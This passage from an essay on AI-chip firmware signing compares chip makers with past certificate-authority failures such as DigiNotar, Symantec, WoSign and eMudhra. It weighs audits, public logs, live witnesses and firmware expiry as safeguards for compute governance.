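Google has kept a public log of the factory images for its Pixel phones since 2021. An owner can compute the digest of the software on her phone and check whether it is in the log. The phone doesn't verify this when it starts, so the log protects owners only if somebody checks.

Sigstore, an open-source project, does something similar for software developers. A developer logs in to an ordinary online account and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. She signs her program, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key, so there is no long-lived key to steal. A chip maker can't copy the whole arrangement because a chip needs a fixed public key, but the maker could use the same kind of log.

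Neither log shows whether the software is any good. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, tries to assess this through its S.A.F.E. program. An equipment maker hires an approved security firm to review its firmware's source code. The firm then publishes a short report with the digest of the version it reviewed, which a buyer can compare with the digest of the firmware on her own equipment.

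The maker still chooses and pays the reviewer, just as a CA chooses and pays its auditor. But the reviewer reads the code, and the digest makes the scope of the review much clearer than the scope of DigiNotar's certificate of conformity. However, the report applies to only one version, so a maker that releases firmware every month needs a review every month.

### Limits of a firmware log

**Chips without a connection.** A chip in an isolated data centre can check a proof that arrives on a disk with the firmware, but it can't check whether somebody has since identified the firmware as malicious. Petrie and Aarne propose a partial remedy in which each licence sets the lowest firmware version that the chip may run. Staff can deliver licences by any channel. If a chip needs a new licence every three months, it can keep running withdrawn firmware for at most three months.

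A maker that keeps its firmware secret can still log a digest of the code. Outsiders then know that a version exists and when the maker logged it, but nothing about its contents. An independent reviewer could fill some of this gap by inspecting the code under a confidentiality agreement.

A log of signed firmware works well against a thief who has stolen the signing key, because the chip maker can spot firmware it never released, just as Google spots certificates it never ordered. But if the maker is dishonest, or its government has ordered it to sign a special version for one customer, the maker won't complain about the entry. Nobody else has a natural reason to watch the log, so large cloud companies or foreign governments would have to ask about every entry that doesn't match a public release. They may not do this. Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 were in certificate logs for months before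 anyone objected.

The log doesn't show how firmware behaves, so a release with a back door can have a valid signature and a correct log entry. The log does preserve the evidence, so the maker can't later deny having released that version.

### Four past failures at a chip signer

The next table shows what four of the CA failures would look like at a chip maker. A live witness is an independent person who attends the key ceremony and every signing session and holds a smartcard that the HSM requires before it will sign. The log column is for a system in which verifiers reject unlogged firmware and somebody reads the log entries.

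| Failure | At a chip maker | Yearly audit | Public log | Test of the finished key | Live witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder (DigiNotar) | Someone takes over the signing server and has the HSM sign bad firmware | Perhaps the weak network, but not the break-in in time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delegated partner (Symantec) | A contractor approves an unreviewed image, and the maker signs it | Perhaps, if the contractor is in scope | Partly | No | Unlikely |
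| Backdating (WoSign) | The maker gives new firmware an old date to escape a new rule | Unlikely | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak key (eMudhra) | A script damages the key before the public half goes into the chips | Only if the auditor compares fingerprints | Not the fault itself | Yes | If the witness compares fingerprints |

In the intruder's case, the witness's smartcard would stop anyone from signing remotely between sessions. But the intruder could replace the file before a session, and the witness would then help sign the replacement. To prevent this, the witness has to compare the file's digest with one from a separate computer that built the same firmware.

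The partner's case is realistic. Petrie and Aarne note that several manufacturers supply components for a single AI accelerator, and that these components typically have their own firmware. A log would record the contractor's image but not the fact that the contractor skipped the review, and a witness would see only approvals that looked normal.

If a law required location checks in every firmware version released after a certain day, a maker might backdate new firmware to avoid them. The log's date would reveal this, as Certificate Transparency timestamps did at WoSign. The maker could claim that it signed the image earlier and forgot to log it, so the rule should date firmware by its log entry.

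A weak key would be much worse at a chip maker than it was at eMudhra. eMudhra could revoke its weak certificates, and its customers could get new ones elsewhere. A chip maker that has built a weak public key into a million chips can't change it unless the chips have room for a spare key. So before production starts, someone should run the two checks that eMudhra skipped, a strength test and a comparison of fingerprints.

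A log would not reveal that a key is weak, though it would show any firmware that an attacker signed with that key and logged. If the maker publishes the public key, anyone can test it for weakness, as Wayne did with eMudhra's.

### Where the comparison with websites breaks

A chip signer is in some ways easier to check than a CA. It signs far fewer things, so an auditor can examine every signature and a witness can attend every session. A chip also accepts firmware from only one maker, or a few if it contains several makers' components, whereas a browser accepts certificates from any CA on its list. So if one chip maker loses its key, the other makers' chips are safe.

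But a single bad signature also matters more for chip firmware, because one malicious image can run on every chip of a model. An auditor can reasonably treat a few bad certificates among millions as immaterial, but an audit standard for chip signers should not allow this for any unapproved signature.

A website that loses confidence in its CA can buy a certificate from another one the same day, but the owner of an AI chip can change the signer only by replacing the chip. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI investigation suggesting that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. By comparison, Symantec's customers needed at most 19 months to move to another CA.

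No organisation has the power over chip makers that root programs have over CAs. The Commerce Department can refuse to let a maker export, and big cloud companies can refuse to buy, but neither can make chips already in use reject the maker's signature. Even if they could, doing so would stop the chips from accepting security fixes, and bad firmware already on them might keep running because a firmware signature doesn't normally expire.

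A three-month expiry on firmware, as in the treaty version of flexHEG, would limit how long chips could run code from a signer that is no longer trusted, much as short certificate lifetimes do for websites. Expiry would also let the approvers shut the chips down by refusing to renew the firmware, and the text Huizenga offered shows how wary Congress is of requiring a kill switch.

Without something like a root program, an audit report may have no reader who can act on it. Mozilla was slow to act on KPMG's warnings about Symantec even though it could have removed the company. A chip maker with a qualified report might face no consequences unless its export licences or largest contracts depended on a clean one.

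### Audits, logs or both

Auditors can see things that no log contains, such as who can enter the signing room, whether the server that builds the firmware is isolated, and whether the person who approved a release had authority to do so. Audits need no change to the chips, and they work for secret firmware and isolated data centres. Accountants and ETSI assessors already have criteria for key ceremonies and HSMs that a new scheme could adapt.

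The record of certificate authorities is a reason not to rely on audits alone, since DigiNotar, WoSign and eMudhra had all passed audits. A chip maker would also probably choose its own auditor and decide what to show them.

One argument for logs is that public records exposed Symantec's test certificates and WoSign's backdating. A log works all year and doesn't depend on the chip maker's list of what it signed. It also discourages secret orders, because a government that wanted special firmware for one customer would have to leave a public trace. However, Certificate Transparency became effective only when Chrome began to reject unlogged certificates, and no chip buyer or government yet enforces logging for AI chip firmware.

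Audits and logs cover some of each other's weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. Auditors of CrossCert and Sectigo worked from incomplete lists that their clients had supplied. With a log that verifiers enforce, the auditor starts from a list that the maker can't shorten, and can ask to see the approval and review behind every entry. The auditor can also examine logged firmware that the public isn't allowed to see.

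For chips already in data centres, NVIDIA could take a cheap first step by publishing its reference manifests in a public log run by another organisation. Customers and governments could then check that NVIDIA's service was comparing their chips with the same manifests as everyone else's. If the Chip Security Act passes in something like its June form, the Commerce Department could require such a log and an audit of the signing key before accepting a location check that runs in firmware.
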